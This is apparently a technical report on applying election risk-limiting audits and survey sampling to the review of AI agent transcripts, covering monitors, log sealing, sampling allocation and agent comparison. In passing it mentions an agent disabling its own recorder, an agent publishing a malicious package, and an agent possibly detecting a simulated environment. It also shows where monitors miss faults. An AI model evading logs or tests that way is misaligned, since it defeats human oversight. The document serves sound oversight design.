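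*ALPHA* (2022) introduces a successor to BRAVO that replaces the fixed reported share with an estimate that starts there and moves towards the winner's share of the ballots read so far. Suppose the reported share is 60% and is given the weight of 100 ballots. If 55 of the first 100 ballots read are for the winner, the next bet uses 57.5%. The estimate depends only on earlier ballots, so the risk limit still holds, for the reason given in the previous section. The method also works when auditors draw ballots without putting them back, which BRAVO can't handle.

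A monitor's estimate of the week's bad rate is also likely to be roughly right but not exact. The shop can use it as a starting guess for its own score as long as it lets the reviews correct that guess.

### What the audits cost in practice

Hall's team, which included Stark and county election staff, ran the first four risk-limiting audits in California in 2008. All four compared batches and used a risk limit of 25%, because the main aim was to learn how to run such audits.

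| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Batches checked | Ballots checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 12 of 18 | 4,336 |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 6 of 114 | 2,585 |
| Marin County, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 14 of 544 | 3,347 |
| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 16 of 152 | 7,105 |

None of the audits led to a full count. The smallest contest required checking more ballots than one twenty times its size, because it was close and had so few batches that an error in one could have changed the result. The team drew six of the eight batches of polling-place ballots, which leaves a 25% chance of missing a single bad batch, and did the same for the postal ballots. The same arithmetic applies to finding a single catastrophe, but checking such a large share was practical here only because there were eight batches instead of 10,000.

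The Measure A tally cost only $1,501, or 35 cents a ballot. The statisticians spent most of their time retyping results that the election software couldn't export in a usable form, and in Yolo this took longer than the counting. Hall and colleagues concluded that the methods were still too complex for routine large-scale use. Eleven years later, Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) still warned that older systems generally don't export batch subtotals in a usable form.

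Before drawing any ballots, officials also need a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each batch contains. They can't simply take it from the machines they are auditing, and counting every batch by hand means handling every ballot. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states this counting takes 95% to 99% of the time for an audit at moderate margins.

Under one proposal, officials get a rough trusted size for each batch, for example by weighing it, and check the machines' exact figures against that. They then count a random selection of batches by hand. If all of these match, any remaining errors in the manifest are probably too small to matter, and the audit's risk limit includes the chance that they aren't. In a model of California at a 3% margin, this makes a ballot-comparison audit about 438 times faster overall and a ballot-polling audit 27 times faster. No state has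 yet run such an audit.

Their other proposal deals with ballots that are out of order. Many scanners drop ballots into a bin at random to protect privacy, so finding the ballot for a given record can mean searching a whole batch. Fuller and colleagues instead draw a physical ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the record. If several ballots share a number, they all lead to the same record, and an attacker can put false votes in the unused records, which the audit will never look up. The audit therefore also checks the sampled ballots for repeated numbers. In Connecticut at a 1% margin, this takes 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

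### Matching ballots to transcripts

An auditor of agents could borrow almost every part of this.

| Election audit | Agent audit |
|---|---|
| Reported winner | claim that fewer than 1% of transcripts are bad |
| Batch of ballots | transcript |
| Ballot | step |
| Machine record of a ballot | monitor's verdict |
| Paper trail | log that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Ballot manifest | independent list of the week's runs |
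| Public roll of dice | random seed drawn after sealing the logs |
| Full hand count | reading every transcript |

A machine record cuts the sample in an election audit by a factor of ten, but it helps the shop much less. If 30 of the week's 10,000 transcripts are bad and a perfect monitor flags exactly those, the shop can count all 30 as bad without reading them. For the week to reach 100 bad transcripts, at least 70 of the 9,970 unflagged ones would have to be bad, and 426 clean reads rule that out. Without the monitor, Wald's test with a reference rate of 0.3% would take about 880 reads on average, so the monitor roughly halves the reading. It can't do better because nearly all of a good week's transcripts are acceptable, which leaves little noise for the monitor's verdicts to remove.

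A realistic monitor may not save any review time. With the 80% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the shop's earlier example, it would flag about 520 transcripts in the same week. The shop can't count all of those as bad and still pass, and reading them would take 261 hours, more than the week's budget. The risk limit holds however bad the monitor is, because reviewers check its verdicts against a random sample, but a worse monitor makes the audit longer.

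The shop must also lock the monitor's verdicts before it draws the sample, as election officials do with vote subtotals. Otherwise, somebody could correct the monitor's mistakes only on the sampled transcripts.

### Making the log worth auditing

A risk-limiting audit checks the vote count against the paper ballots. Stark writes that if the ballots are wrong, it isn't clear what the audit accomplishes. He is particularly critical of machines that print a ballot from the voter's touch-screen choices. In experiments, voters rarely checked the printout and rarely noticed errors in it, even when told to look, so the printout is largely the machine's record of what the voter wanted.

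An agent's written commentary has the same defect, because the system under audit produces it. Tool-call records kept by the servers that carry out the calls are much better evidence. If the agent's log shows a $70 refund and the payment provider's shows $140, the reviewer should believe the provider. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the record. An agent that can stop its own recorder, as one did in the runs Rahman's team studied, can leave a log that is accurate but incomplete.

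Before any sampling, Benaloh and colleagues want a "compliance audit", which looks for strong evidence that officials kept the paper trail intact. Without that evidence, nobody should declare a winner, even if there is no sign of tampering. The shop's equivalent would be to confirm that the agent's account can't write to the log store and that recording had no gaps, alongside the earlier check of the provider's refunds against the transcripts. Matching a refund to its transcript corresponds to drawing a physical ballot and looking up its number. It needs the same test for duplicates, because if two runs share a transcript number, one of them could go unnoticed.

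The shop can then seal the logs and draw the sample:

1. At the end of the week, it closes the list of transcripts and computes a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that practically nobody could reproduce with a different file.
2. It gives the codes, together with the monitor's verdicts, to someone outside the team.
3. Only then does it roll dice in front of witnesses to produce a seed, and feeds the seed to a published random-number generator.
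4. Each number between 0 and 1 picks a transcript: 0.48213 × 10,000, rounded up, is transcript 4,822.
5. Reviewers recompute the hash of every transcript they open and compare it with the sealed code.

The order matters because anyone who knew the sample in advance could tidy up those transcripts, or misbehave only in the others. For the same reason, the shop can roll the dice only once. Benaloh and colleagues add a secret random number, called a salt, to each record before computing its code, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about what the record contains. The shop should do the same because its transcripts contain customers' details.

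All of this takes a few seconds of computing and perhaps an hour of somebody's time. It proves that nobody changed the log after sealing, but not that the log was accurate when the servers wrote it. An engineer could still alter a transcript before the log is sealed on Friday evening. Sealing each step as it happens mostly prevents this, but requires a separate machine that the agent's engineers don't control.

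The shop already counts unreadable transcripts as bad. Election auditors similarly treat a ballot they can't find as the worst possible vote, which Stark's paper calls turning phantoms into evil zombies. This works only if they know the largest number of ballots there could be. Suppose the payment provider's list implies 10,000 runs, but the shop has only 9,960 transcripts. If the shop counts a missing transcript as bad only when it is drawn, 299 draws have only about a 30% chance of avoiding all 40. The shop can instead count all 40 as bad at the outset and sample from the rest, as Hall's team did with 11 very small batches in Yolo County. It then has to rule out 60 more bad transcripts among the 9,960, which takes 496 clean reads. Losing 0.4% of the logs therefore raises the reading time from 150 hours to 248, which uses up the rest of the week's budget.

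### A batch is a sum and a transcript isn't

A batch's vote total is the sum of the votes on its ballots, so officials who check single ballots and officials who recount whole batches are examining the same quantity at different levels of detail. The choice between them depends only on how much work each takes. Reviewing an agent's steps and reviewing its whole transcript don't measure the same thing, because a transcript can be bad even when none of its steps is, as in the split lamp refund.

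The simplest fix is to treat the whole transcript as the ballot. Each item then takes 30 minutes to check instead of 3, but checking 299 of them supports the 1% claim and also covers combinations of steps.

The shop could instead keep checking steps and add a separate statement for each dangerous combination, such as "no order received more than $100 in refunds without approval". A program can use the payment records to test that statement on all 10,000 transcripts. Setting up the test takes an engineer a day or two, and under the SHANGRLA logic the shop doesn't have to split its risk limit to add the statement. But somebody has to think of the combination first, and the statement about steps still takes 14,978 checks if each bad transcript may contain only one bad step.

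Assuming that bad transcripts contain many bad steps would shrink that number, but the assumption isn't safe. New Jersey's election law allowed a similar shortcut, letting auditors assume that at most 20% of the votes in any district were wrong. If that were true, a wrong outcome would require errors in many districts, which a small sample would easily find. Hall and colleagues call such assumptions neither reasonable nor defensible. In Humboldt County, California, the software silently dropped a batch of 197 ballots, an error of 100% for that batch.

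### Somebody has to decide what counts as bad

Most voters fill in the oval, so officials argue about only a small number of marks. Those marks can still affect the result. Al Franken won a Senate seat in Minnesota on a hand recount largely because people read some ballots differently from the machines. In most states, the law settles these disputes by making a full recount binding once officials have ruled on the ambiguous ballots. Rivest defines the right answer as the result of a full and correct manual count, though he admits this is an idealised notion because people make mistakes in counting.

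No law settles whether an agent's email "promised" a customer something. Reviewers may disagree about a sizable share of transcripts, especially if the rules are vague, so two teams with identical logs could report different rates of bad transcripts.

The shop can copy the legal solution by writing down what each rule means, with examples, appointing a small panel for disputed cases, and defining "bad" as whatever the panel would decide. If reviewers refer one transcript in ten, and a panel of three reads each of those in full, 299 reads produce 30 referrals and 45 extra hours, for a total of about 195 hours, which is within budget. Having two people read everything independently would take 299 hours, which is over budget. The panel has to rule without knowing whether the week will pass, because one doubtful case can decide the result of an all-clean audit.

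This fix makes clear what the claim means, but the claim could still be false. An outsider who thinks the panel is lenient will learn little from a pass, so the shop should publish the rules and the hard cases along with the result. The panel can also miss things, which the section on reviewer mistakes covers.

### The full count may be too expensive or too late

Election officials can count every ballot by hand when they must, and can finish before anyone takes office. In Pottawattamie County, Iowa, misconfigured scanners gave the wrong result in two contests in a 2006 primary. The county auditor ordered a hand count, which corrected both results.

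The shop would need 5,000 hours, or 20 weeks of its budget, to read every transcript from one week. By then the agents would have produced another 200,000 transcripts. A strong model could read them all much faster, but its errors would become errors in the full count. If the shop has no credible plan for a full count, it isn't running a risk-limiting audit as Hall and colleagues define it, because nothing guarantees that a wrong result gets corrected.

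The shop can still keep the part of the guarantee that limits false passes. It can refuse to pass a week when a sample is inconclusive, whereas election officials still have to name a winner. It might decide in advance that after an inconclusive audit, a manager approves every refund until a later week passes. If a good week then fails by bad luck, managers lose some time, which is a much smaller mistake than unseating the rightful winner of an election. But the fallback has to be something the shop will actually do. If the rule is to shut down all customer service after one bad transcript, the shop will probably abandon it the first time it applies.

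The problem of timing is harder to fix, because a review after the fact can't undo every error. Some agent errors can be corrected later, like the ones in Iowa. A shop, for example, can usually recover a refund or write to a customer again. Others can't be fully undone, such as the malicious package that Claude published. They are more like the programming error in Carteret County, North Carolina, that permanently lost more than 4,000 votes in the 2004 election.

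The closest equivalent to certification is to delay the irreversible step until the audit has passed. The shop could let the agent approve refunds during the week but hold the money until then. Its reviewers need about three working days for 299 reads, so a customer who complained on Monday might wait ten days for $70. Holding only refunds above $100 would spare most customers the wait, but it would also exempt the split lamp refund. The audit comes too late to protect against actions that can't wait, such as replies to customers or commands on a live server, so these need live checks or hard limits in the software.

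### The agent changes after the audit

An election audit covers a set of ballots that is fixed once the polls close, and its result isn't used to certify later elections. But people want to use an audit of an agent's transcripts from last week to decide whether to leave it running next week.

Updates make this risky even within a week. Suppose the shop's old agent handles 9,000 transcripts without error, and a new version handles the last 1,000 and gets 50 wrong. The overall bad rate is 0.5%, so passing the week is correct, and an audit that requires 299 clean reads will pass it about 22% of the time. If the new version then handles all 10,000 of next week's transcripts, it will get about 500 wrong.

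The shop should record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with each transcript, and make a separate claim for each version of the agent. A 1% claim about the new version's 1,000 transcripts requires 258 clean reads, nearly as many as the claim about the whole week requires. Claims for both versions require 552 reads, or 276 hours, which exceeds the budget. A shop that updates its agent every day doesn't have enough review hours to audit each version separately at this tolerance, so it has to update less often or accept a looser claim.

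Auditing the new version before it takes over requires less work. The shop sends it a random 300 of the week's complaints, holds the refunds, and reads all 300 transcripts. This takes 150 hours per release and delays those customers. If every transcript is clean, the audit supports a claim that this version mishandles at most 1% of complaints like this week's. Replaying old complaints in a simulated shop would avoid the delay, but the agent may detect that the payment system is fake, and the results would only show how it behaves in the simulation.

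A random sample can't cover runs that don't exist yet, so any claim about next month's runs depends on the agent and its customers staying much as they were. But customers may discover which requests the agent grants too easily and tell their friends, and the company that hosts the model may change it without the shop changing anything. The shop can set each pass to expire after, say, four weeks or at the next update, whichever comes first. At 150 hours a pass, this is manageable as long as updates come less than once a week.

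## Dividing review time between transcripts and steps

With 250 hours a week, the shop can read 500 whole transcripts, check 5,000 individual steps, or do some of both. A shop that wants to find bad transcripts should divide the time differently from one that wants to estimate how common they are. In both cases, the best division depends heavily on how many bad steps a bad transcript contains.

### Faults found per minute

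When a reviewer reads a random transcript in full, the chance of finding a fault is the share of transcripts that are bad, p, times the catch rate of whole reads. A step check opens a random transcript and examines one of its m steps. If each bad transcript has k bad steps, the chance of finding one is p × (k/m) × the catch rate of step checks. Dividing each chance by its cost in minutes gives the faults found per minute. Since p appears in both results it cancels, and whole reads find more when

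whole-read catch rate ÷ whole-read cost > (k ÷ m) × step catch rate ÷ step cost

The shop can therefore use this rule without knowing how common bad transcripts are.

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the bad steps they examine. With one bad step in 50, the right-hand side is (1/50) × 0.9/3, or 0.006 per minute, so reviewers who spend 30 minutes reading each whole transcript need to catch only 18% of bad transcripts to do better than with step checks. With five bad steps, they need to catch 90%. With six or more, they would find less per minute than with step checks even if they caught every bad transcript.

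In a week with 100 bad transcripts, checking 5,000 steps would find about one of them if k is 1, between four and five if k is 5, and nine if k is 10. Reading 500 whole transcripts would find three or four whatever k is, if reviewers catch 70% of the bad transcripts they read.

Here k is the average number of bad steps across all bad transcripts, including those with none, like the split lamp refund. If half the bad transcripts have no bad steps and the others have two each, k is 1 and the break-even is again 18%. However, no number of isolated step checks would find the first half, and the average doesn't reflect this.

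How easy it is to beat a catch rate of 18% depends on the fault. Mohammadi's step-checking monitor caught only 9 of 50 invented promises (18%), even though it had access to the whole transcript.

### Checking more steps once a transcript is open

A reviewer checking a single step spends two of the three minutes on orientation. The reviewer can then check further steps in a minute each, which makes step review more competitive with whole reads. The table shows the catch rate that whole reads need to match step review, assuming that the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of recognising each bad step and that recognising one is enough to mark the transcript as bad.

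| Steps checked in each opened transcript | Minutes | 1 bad step | 2 bad steps | 5 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 7 | 39% | 74% | cannot match |
| 10 | 12 | 45% | 83% | cannot match |
| 50 | 52 | 52% | 57% | 58% |

If a bad transcript has only one bad step, the reviewer should keep checking steps in the same transcript, because each new step is as likely to be the bad one as the step before it, and the reviewer has already taken the time to get oriented. If a bad transcript has five bad steps, the reviewer finds the most bad transcripts per minute by checking about six steps in each transcript and then moving on. Six checks expose a bad transcript only about 45% of the time, but after that, the next few minutes are better used on a new transcript.

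Vets face the same problem when they look for disease in herds. Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, has a tool that calculates how many herds to test, and how many animals in each, to reach a set chance of detection at the lowest cost. It allows for tests that miss infected animals, but assumes that somebody follows up every positive result to rule out false alarms.

The shop could set a similar target, such as a 95% chance of finding at least one bad transcript if 1% are bad. If each bad transcript has five bad steps, checking six steps from each of 668 transcripts meets the target in 89 hours. If each has only one, the same method takes 370 hours, well over budget. Reading whole transcripts with a 70% catch rate takes 214 hours in both cases.

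A shop that doesn't know k should therefore begin with whole reads. The time they take doesn't depend on k, they can find split refunds, and they let the shop measure k, as long as reviewers count all the bad steps in each bad transcript instead of stopping at the first. In the software runs that Rahman's team studied, another wrong step followed a wrong one 40% of the time, so the average burst was about 1.7 steps long. If each of the shop's bad transcripts had one such burst, whole reads would probably be the better choice.

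### Estimating a rate from steps that resemble each other

To estimate how often its agents take a bad step, the shop could draw transcripts at random and then a few steps within each, which statisticians call two-stage sampling. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) describes how large household surveys in developing countries do this. Staff draw small areas from a census list, make a fresh list of the households in each, and interview a fixed number.

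People in one village tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview there adds less information than the first interview in a new village. The intracluster correlation, r, measures this resemblance. At r = 0 two steps from the same transcript are no more alike than any other two, while at r = 1 all the steps in a transcript are the same and one reveals the rest. If the shop checks s steps in each transcript, its sample is worth

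number of steps checked ÷ (1 + (s − 1) × r)

independent steps. The divisor is the design effect, and Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, derives it by comparing the variance of a two-stage sample with that of a simple random sample of the same size. For 300 steps taken from 6 transcripts, s is 50. At r = 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 300 steps are worth only about 51 independent ones.

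Drawing every step from a different transcript would avoid this loss but repeat the orientation every time. The table shows what 250 hours buys.

| Steps per transcript | Transcripts opened | Steps checked | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 6,818 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 7,692 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 6,579 | 2,273 |
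| 50 | 288 | 14,400 | 2,441 | 565 |

The classical formula for the best number of steps per transcript is

√( (orientation cost ÷ step cost) × (1 − r) ÷ r )

The shop's cost ratio is 2, so at r = 0.1 the formula gives √(2 × 9), or about 4.2. At r = 0.5 it gives about 1.4, which explains the tie between one and two in the table. The result doesn't depend on the total budget, so a shop with twice the hours should open twice as many transcripts and check the same number of steps in each.

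Household surveys use much larger clusters because travelling to another village costs far more than interviewing one more woman. The cost ratio averaged 20 in the eight surveys for which Aliaga and Ren calculate an optimum, and r averaged 0.06 across 48 surveys. With these averages, the best number is about 18 women per area.

The shop can estimate r from the number of bad steps in its bad transcripts. If a reviewer finds one bad step in a transcript where k of the m steps are bad, the chance that another step drawn at random from that transcript is also bad is (k − 1)/(m − 1). When bad transcripts are rare, this is almost exactly r. With 50 steps per transcript, an r of 0.1 means about six bad steps in each bad transcript, and an r of 0.5 means about half the steps are bad. If each bad transcript has only one bad step, r is about zero, and the best plan is to check every step of each transcript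 opened, which matches the result of the calculation for finding lone faults.

The shop doesn't need to know r precisely. At r = 0.1, checking three to six steps per transcript loses less than 3% of the best plan's value. Planning the size of a two-stage sample as if every step were independent is a bigger danger. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* tells auditors to enlarge a two-stage sample by 20% to compensate for its extra sampling risk. With four steps per transcript at r = 0.1, the sample would need to be 30% larger.

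When transcripts differ in length, a plain average can misestimate the share of steps that are bad. Suppose half the transcripts have 20 steps, of which 0.1% are bad, and half have 80, of which 0.4% are bad. The true step rate is 0.34%, because most steps are in the long transcripts. If the shop draws transcripts with equal chances and checks four steps in each, its average will be around 0.25%. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations*, by Innocenti, Candel and colleagues, studies designs for clusters whose size is related to the quantity being measured. In one design, each cluster's chance of selection is proportional to its size, and every selected cluster supplies the same number of items. For the shop, this makes an 80-step transcript four times as likely to be drawn as a 20-step one. Every step then has the same chance of being checked, so the plain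 average estimates the true rate without bias.

### Dividing reads between flagged and unflagged transcripts

Random draws treat all transcripts alike, but most teams will have a monitor that assesses each one (the next section covers how monitors produce their flags). Suppose a fairly strict monitor flags 200 of the week's 10,000 transcripts, and 20% of those are bad, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,800. The week then has 40 bad transcripts that were flagged and 49 that were not, for an overall rate of 0.89%.

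To estimate that rate from 500 whole reads, the shop can apply a rule that Neyman (1934) proved for surveys. For a fixed sample size, the estimate is most precise if each group's share of the sample is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no result, a group's standard deviation is √(rate × (1 − rate)), where the rate is that group's own.

- Flagged: 200 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 80
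- Unflagged: 9,800 × √(0.005 × 0.995) = 691

The unflagged group gets 691/771 of the reads, or about 90%, even though flagged transcripts are 40 times as likely to be bad. The unflagged group is 49 times as large, so a small error in its estimated rate changes the overall estimate a lot.

A team that wants to find bad transcripts should instead read all the flagged ones first, because each has a one in five chance of being bad, compared with one in 200 for each unflagged transcript.

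| How 500 reads are divided | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error of the overall rate | Bad transcripts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 10 | 490 | 0.39 points | 4 or 5 |
| Neyman's rule | 52 | 448 | 0.33 points | about 13 |
| All flagged, then a random sample | 200 | 300 | 0.39 points | 41 or 42 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The last column assumes that reviewers miss nothing. Reviewers who read all the flagged transcripts find more than three times as many bad ones as they would under Neyman's rule, and their estimate is still as precise as it would be under proportional sampling. That seems a good choice for most teams, provided that they draw the other 300 at random.

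When the shop combines the two groups, it has to weight each by its share of all transcripts. Suppose it follows Neyman's rule and finds 10 bad transcripts among the 52 flagged ones and 2 among the 448 others. The overall estimate is 2% × 10/52 + 98% × 2/448, or 0.82%. Dividing 12 by 500 would give 2.4%, almost three times as high as it should be.

Neyman's rule depends on guesses about rates that the shop hasn't measured yet. Neyman warns that a wrong adjustment can give a worse estimate than proportional sampling, and generally recommends proportional sampling when nobody knows the groups' standard deviations. The most harmful guess is that the unflagged group has no bad transcripts. That guess sets the group's standard deviation to zero, so the rule gives it no reads and nobody would find out if the guess was wrong.

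Neyman discusses a similar choice in a survey of Polish workers, who might make up 60% of the people in some districts and 5% in others. He doubted that it was always wise to leave out the districts with a low share of workers, because they may contain as many workers in total as the other districts, and those workers' family circumstances may be very different. The shop's unflagged group likewise has more bad transcripts than the flagged group, and they are probably of different kinds, since the monitor missed them.

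When groups differ in cost per item, the rule also makes each group's share inversely proportional to the square root of that cost, according to *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistics office (GUS). If a flagged transcript takes four times as long to judge as one from the other group, the shop should halve the ratio of flagged reads to other reads.

All of this assumes that the shop knows how many reads it will complete. Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* gives an algorithm for choosing which group to sample next, so that the estimate is as precise as its cost allows whenever the work stops. He devised it for an audit of a government database, where the spreads within groups and the relative costs were fairly easy to guess. It would suit a shop whose reviewers often get called away.

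If reviewers don't have time to read the whole flagged group, the order in which they read it matters too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes software that pauses an agent's risky actions for human approval, and treats each pause as using some of a limited supply of human attention. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend not only on how likely something is to be bad, but also on whether intervening would help, how large the impact is and what resources the review takes. A $400 refund that the payment provider hasn't yet sent deserves attention before a $20 refund that the customer has already spent, even if the monitor gives both the same score.

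On a benchmark where reviewers had time to check 20% of the outputs, ranking outputs by risk alone and ranking them by review value performed almost equally on one measure of wrong answers caught. Ranking by review value left less harm unaddressed, but this result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers could act on.

### Drawing in proportion to possible harm

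Flags divide transcripts by how likely they are to be bad. Reviewers can also weight their draws by how much harm each transcript could do, as accountants do when they sample dollars instead of documents. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, describes how the software lists records with a running total in cents and then draws individual cents. If it draws cent 399, the auditor examines the record that covers cents 351 to 425.

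Suppose the shop's agents refunded $600,000 in the week and it has time for 300 reads. It divides $600,000 by 300 to get an interval of $2,000, picks a random starting dollar within the first interval, then takes every 2,000th dollar after that. A transcript that refunded $500 has a 25% chance of selection, and one that refunded $140 has a 7% chance. The shop should use the total for each transcript, since a split refund would otherwise look like two small payments.

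To project the errors it finds, the shop multiplies the fraction of each sampled refund that was wrong by the $2,000 interval. If the $140 lamp refund should never have gone out, it counts as 100% of $2,000. Its transcript had a 7% chance of selection, so it represents about 14.3 (1/0.07) transcripts like itself, and 14.3 × $140 is about $2,000. Adding up the raw errors and scaling by the share of transcripts read would give too much weight to large refunds, because the draw was designed to favour them.

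Items larger than the interval are an exception because the draw is certain to include them, so each represents only itself. In an example from GAO (2026), the interval is $300,000. An error of $50,000 in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, while an error of $100 in a $1,000 item is 10% of the item and so counts as 10% of the interval, or $30,000.

GAO generally recommends the method when auditors know the amount of each item, worry mainly about overstatement, expect little error in total, and can be sure that no error exceeds the recorded amount. Its own auditors use it when they expect errors in at most 10% of items. The shop breaks the condition about recorded amounts when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the record shows $0. A draw based on dollars refunded can never select that case, so the shop could take a separate sample of complaints that its agents closed without paying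 anything.

When harms have no price, the shop has to weight transcripts with points, which will be somewhat arbitrary. It might give 1 point to a transcript in which the agent only looked things up, 5 if the agent wrote to a customer and 20 if it changed an account. If the week has 8,000 look-ups, 1,500 messages and 500 account changes, the total is 25,500 points, so a sample of 500 transcripts has an interval of 51 points. The sample then includes about 2% of the look-ups, 10% of the messages and 39% of the account changes. The shop must set the points before it draws the sample. It can still estimate the ordinary share of bad transcripts by weighting each bad one by 1 divided by its chance of selection, though the estimate will usually be less precise than one from an equal-chance sample.

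Hall and colleagues note that election auditors adopted this kind of sampling from accountants. The auditors draw batches in proportion to the largest error each could contain, where accountants would use an account's dollar value.

### Letting a monitor steer the draw

The ideal weight for each item would combine the amount at stake with the size of the item's error. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, prove a version of this for audits that estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. The estimate would have no variance if the auditor could draw items in proportion to their amount times their true error. Nobody knows the true errors in advance, but an AI system can predict them.

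They built a running-score audit, like the shop's e-process, that can change the chances of selection after every review. It weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection at the time of the draw, which keeps the bets fair. In simulations with a few large transactions and many small ones, drawing in proportion to amount needed far fewer reviews than drawing uniformly. When the AI's predictions were always within 10% of the truth, drawing in proportion to amount times predicted error needed even fewer reviews.

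An accuracy guarantee like that is rare, and no shop has one for its monitor. Without one, the auditor has to allow for the worst possible mismatch between prediction and truth, which can cancel the savings. Shekhar and colleagues offer a safer method called control variates. The auditor still draws items by amount and uses the AI's predictions only to adjust the estimate. If the average predicted error is higher in the sample than in the whole list, the sample probably contains too many bad items, so the auditor lowers the estimate. The method estimates from the reviews how closely the predictions follow the truth, and makes no adjustment if they don't. In simulations with controlled prediction quality, better predictions produced larger savings.

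Random selection would still be necessary even if predictions were perfect. Shekhar and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows every error and has to convince a sceptic by revealing as few items as possible. A small sample is enough if the items are selected at random by a rule the sceptic can check. But if the oracle chooses them, the sceptic has no reason to trust any claim about the unrevealed items until those are too small to matter. The shop has the same problem whenever it shows a regulator transcripts that its own monitor selected.

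### A minimum chance for every transcript

When steering makes some chances of selection very small, the estimate is still correct on average but useless in any particular week. Suppose the monitor scores one bad transcript as so safe that its chance of selection is 1 in 10,000. If the transcript is selected, it counts as 10,000 bad transcripts, as many as the whole week contains. If it isn't, which is nearly certain, the estimate is a little too low.

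A transcript with no chance of selection is a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, study this problem for auditors who must judge a new agent from an older system's logs. If the new agent will often do things that the old system never did, even a large number of logs can't show how well those things will go. If the old system did them rarely, the few examples get large weights, which makes the estimate imprecise. The paper's remedy is to use a limited number of test runs on the situations that the new agent will meet often and the logs barely cover. This improved the estimates in two simple simulated games and in a driving study based on real road logs.

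The shop can set a sampling floor, a minimum chance of review for every transcript, however safe it looks. With a 2% floor, no transcript counts as more than 50, and the floor uses 200 of the 500 reads. It is still weak protection against faults the monitor can't detect. If 49 transcripts have such a fault, reviewers would miss all of them 37% of the time with a 2% floor and 22% of the time with a 3% floor.

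Working backwards from the claim is more useful. To rule out a bad rate of 1% among the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, the shop needs at least 299 clean reads from that group, or about 3% of it. The remaining 201 reads are enough to cover all 200 flagged transcripts. The claim applies only to the unflagged group, so to describe the whole week the shop has to add the bad transcripts it found among the flagged ones. If the true unflagged rate is 0.5%, all 299 reads will be clean only 22% of the time, so in most weeks the shop would have a decent estimate of the rate but couldn't rule out 1%.

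Accounting rules have long required something similar. The 2001 edition of GAO's manual requires that every item have a chance of being selected for a representative sample. The current edition has auditors record in the audit plan whether each selection is a statistical sample, a nonstatistical representative sample, or a selection whose results apply only to the items selected. A team that labeled every reviewed transcript this way would be much less likely to later confuse the transcripts it read because they were flagged with those it chose at random.

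Targeted reads don't spoil an audit if reviewers keep them separate. Hall and colleagues explain that election officials can deliberately pick some batches and still run a rigorous audit, provided the later calculation takes the errors already found as given.

### Buying whole tasks or single runs when comparing agents

A developer choosing between agents has a related allocation problem. With 12 candidates and 500 test tasks there are 6,000 possible runs, each of which may take many steps and cost real money. Panda (2026), in *GateAudit*, applies risk-limiting methods to this choice:

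1. Get a cheap provisional result for every run, for example by stopping each one after 40 steps. Runs that have finished keep their results, and unfinished ones count as failures for now.
2. Name the candidate with the most successes as the provisional winner.
3. Draw unfinished runs at random, complete them, and keep a running score against the hypothesis that each rival is really better.
4. Stop when the evidence rules out every rival. If it never does, complete the remaining runs until the winner is certain.

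With a risk limit of 5%, the procedure names the wrong winner at most 5% of the time. As in SHANGRLA, the developer doesn't have to split the limit between rivals. The version that Panda recommends reserves a fifth of the risk limit for a second stage, which starts a new comparison if the provisional winner looks wrong.

In step 3 the developer can buy either a whole row of the results table, meaning one task for every candidate still in contention, or a single cell, meaning one candidate's run on one task. Setting up a task has a cost, such as loading a database, and a row pays it once for all the candidates. Buying single cells lets the developer skip runs that wouldn't tell them much, but usually involves opening more tasks. If there is no cost for waiting between batches of runs, rows are cheaper when

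setup cost ÷ run cost > extra runs that rows need ÷ extra tasks that cells open

In an invented example, buying rows takes 800 runs on 100 tasks, while buying cells (single runs) takes 214 runs on 120 tasks. Rows need 586 more runs but 20 fewer tasks, so they are cheaper only if setting up a task costs more than 29.3 times as much as a run. The choice flips at the same ratio in Panda's own model with eight candidates.

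Rows also make it easier to compare candidates, an advantage the shop's step sampling doesn't have. All the candidates tend to do worse on an unusually hard task, and comparing them on the same task removes that effect. Resemblance within a cluster therefore makes a comparison easier to estimate, even though it makes an average harder to estimate. Snijders gives the design effect for comparing two treatments within the same hospitals as 1 − r, so at r = 0.1 the comparison needs 10% fewer patients than a simple random sample would.

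### What GateAudit saves

In the main tests, GateAudit completed 54% to 87% fewer runs than a full evaluation. Much of this reduction came from the provisional results, and the statistics sometimes added almost nothing. The table compares GateAudit with a method that uses the same provisional results but no sampling argument, completing runs one after another until the winner is certain. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repairs. On HumanEval+, which has 164 programming problems, the provisional result came from a basic set of tests, and any program that failed those was sure to fail the full set.

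| Benchmark and number of candidates | Runs completed without statistics | Runs completed by GateAudit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 4 | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 | 44.3% | 38.3% |
| HumanEval+, 4 | 63.6% | 39.7% |
| HumanEval+, 12 | 32.5% | 13.4% |

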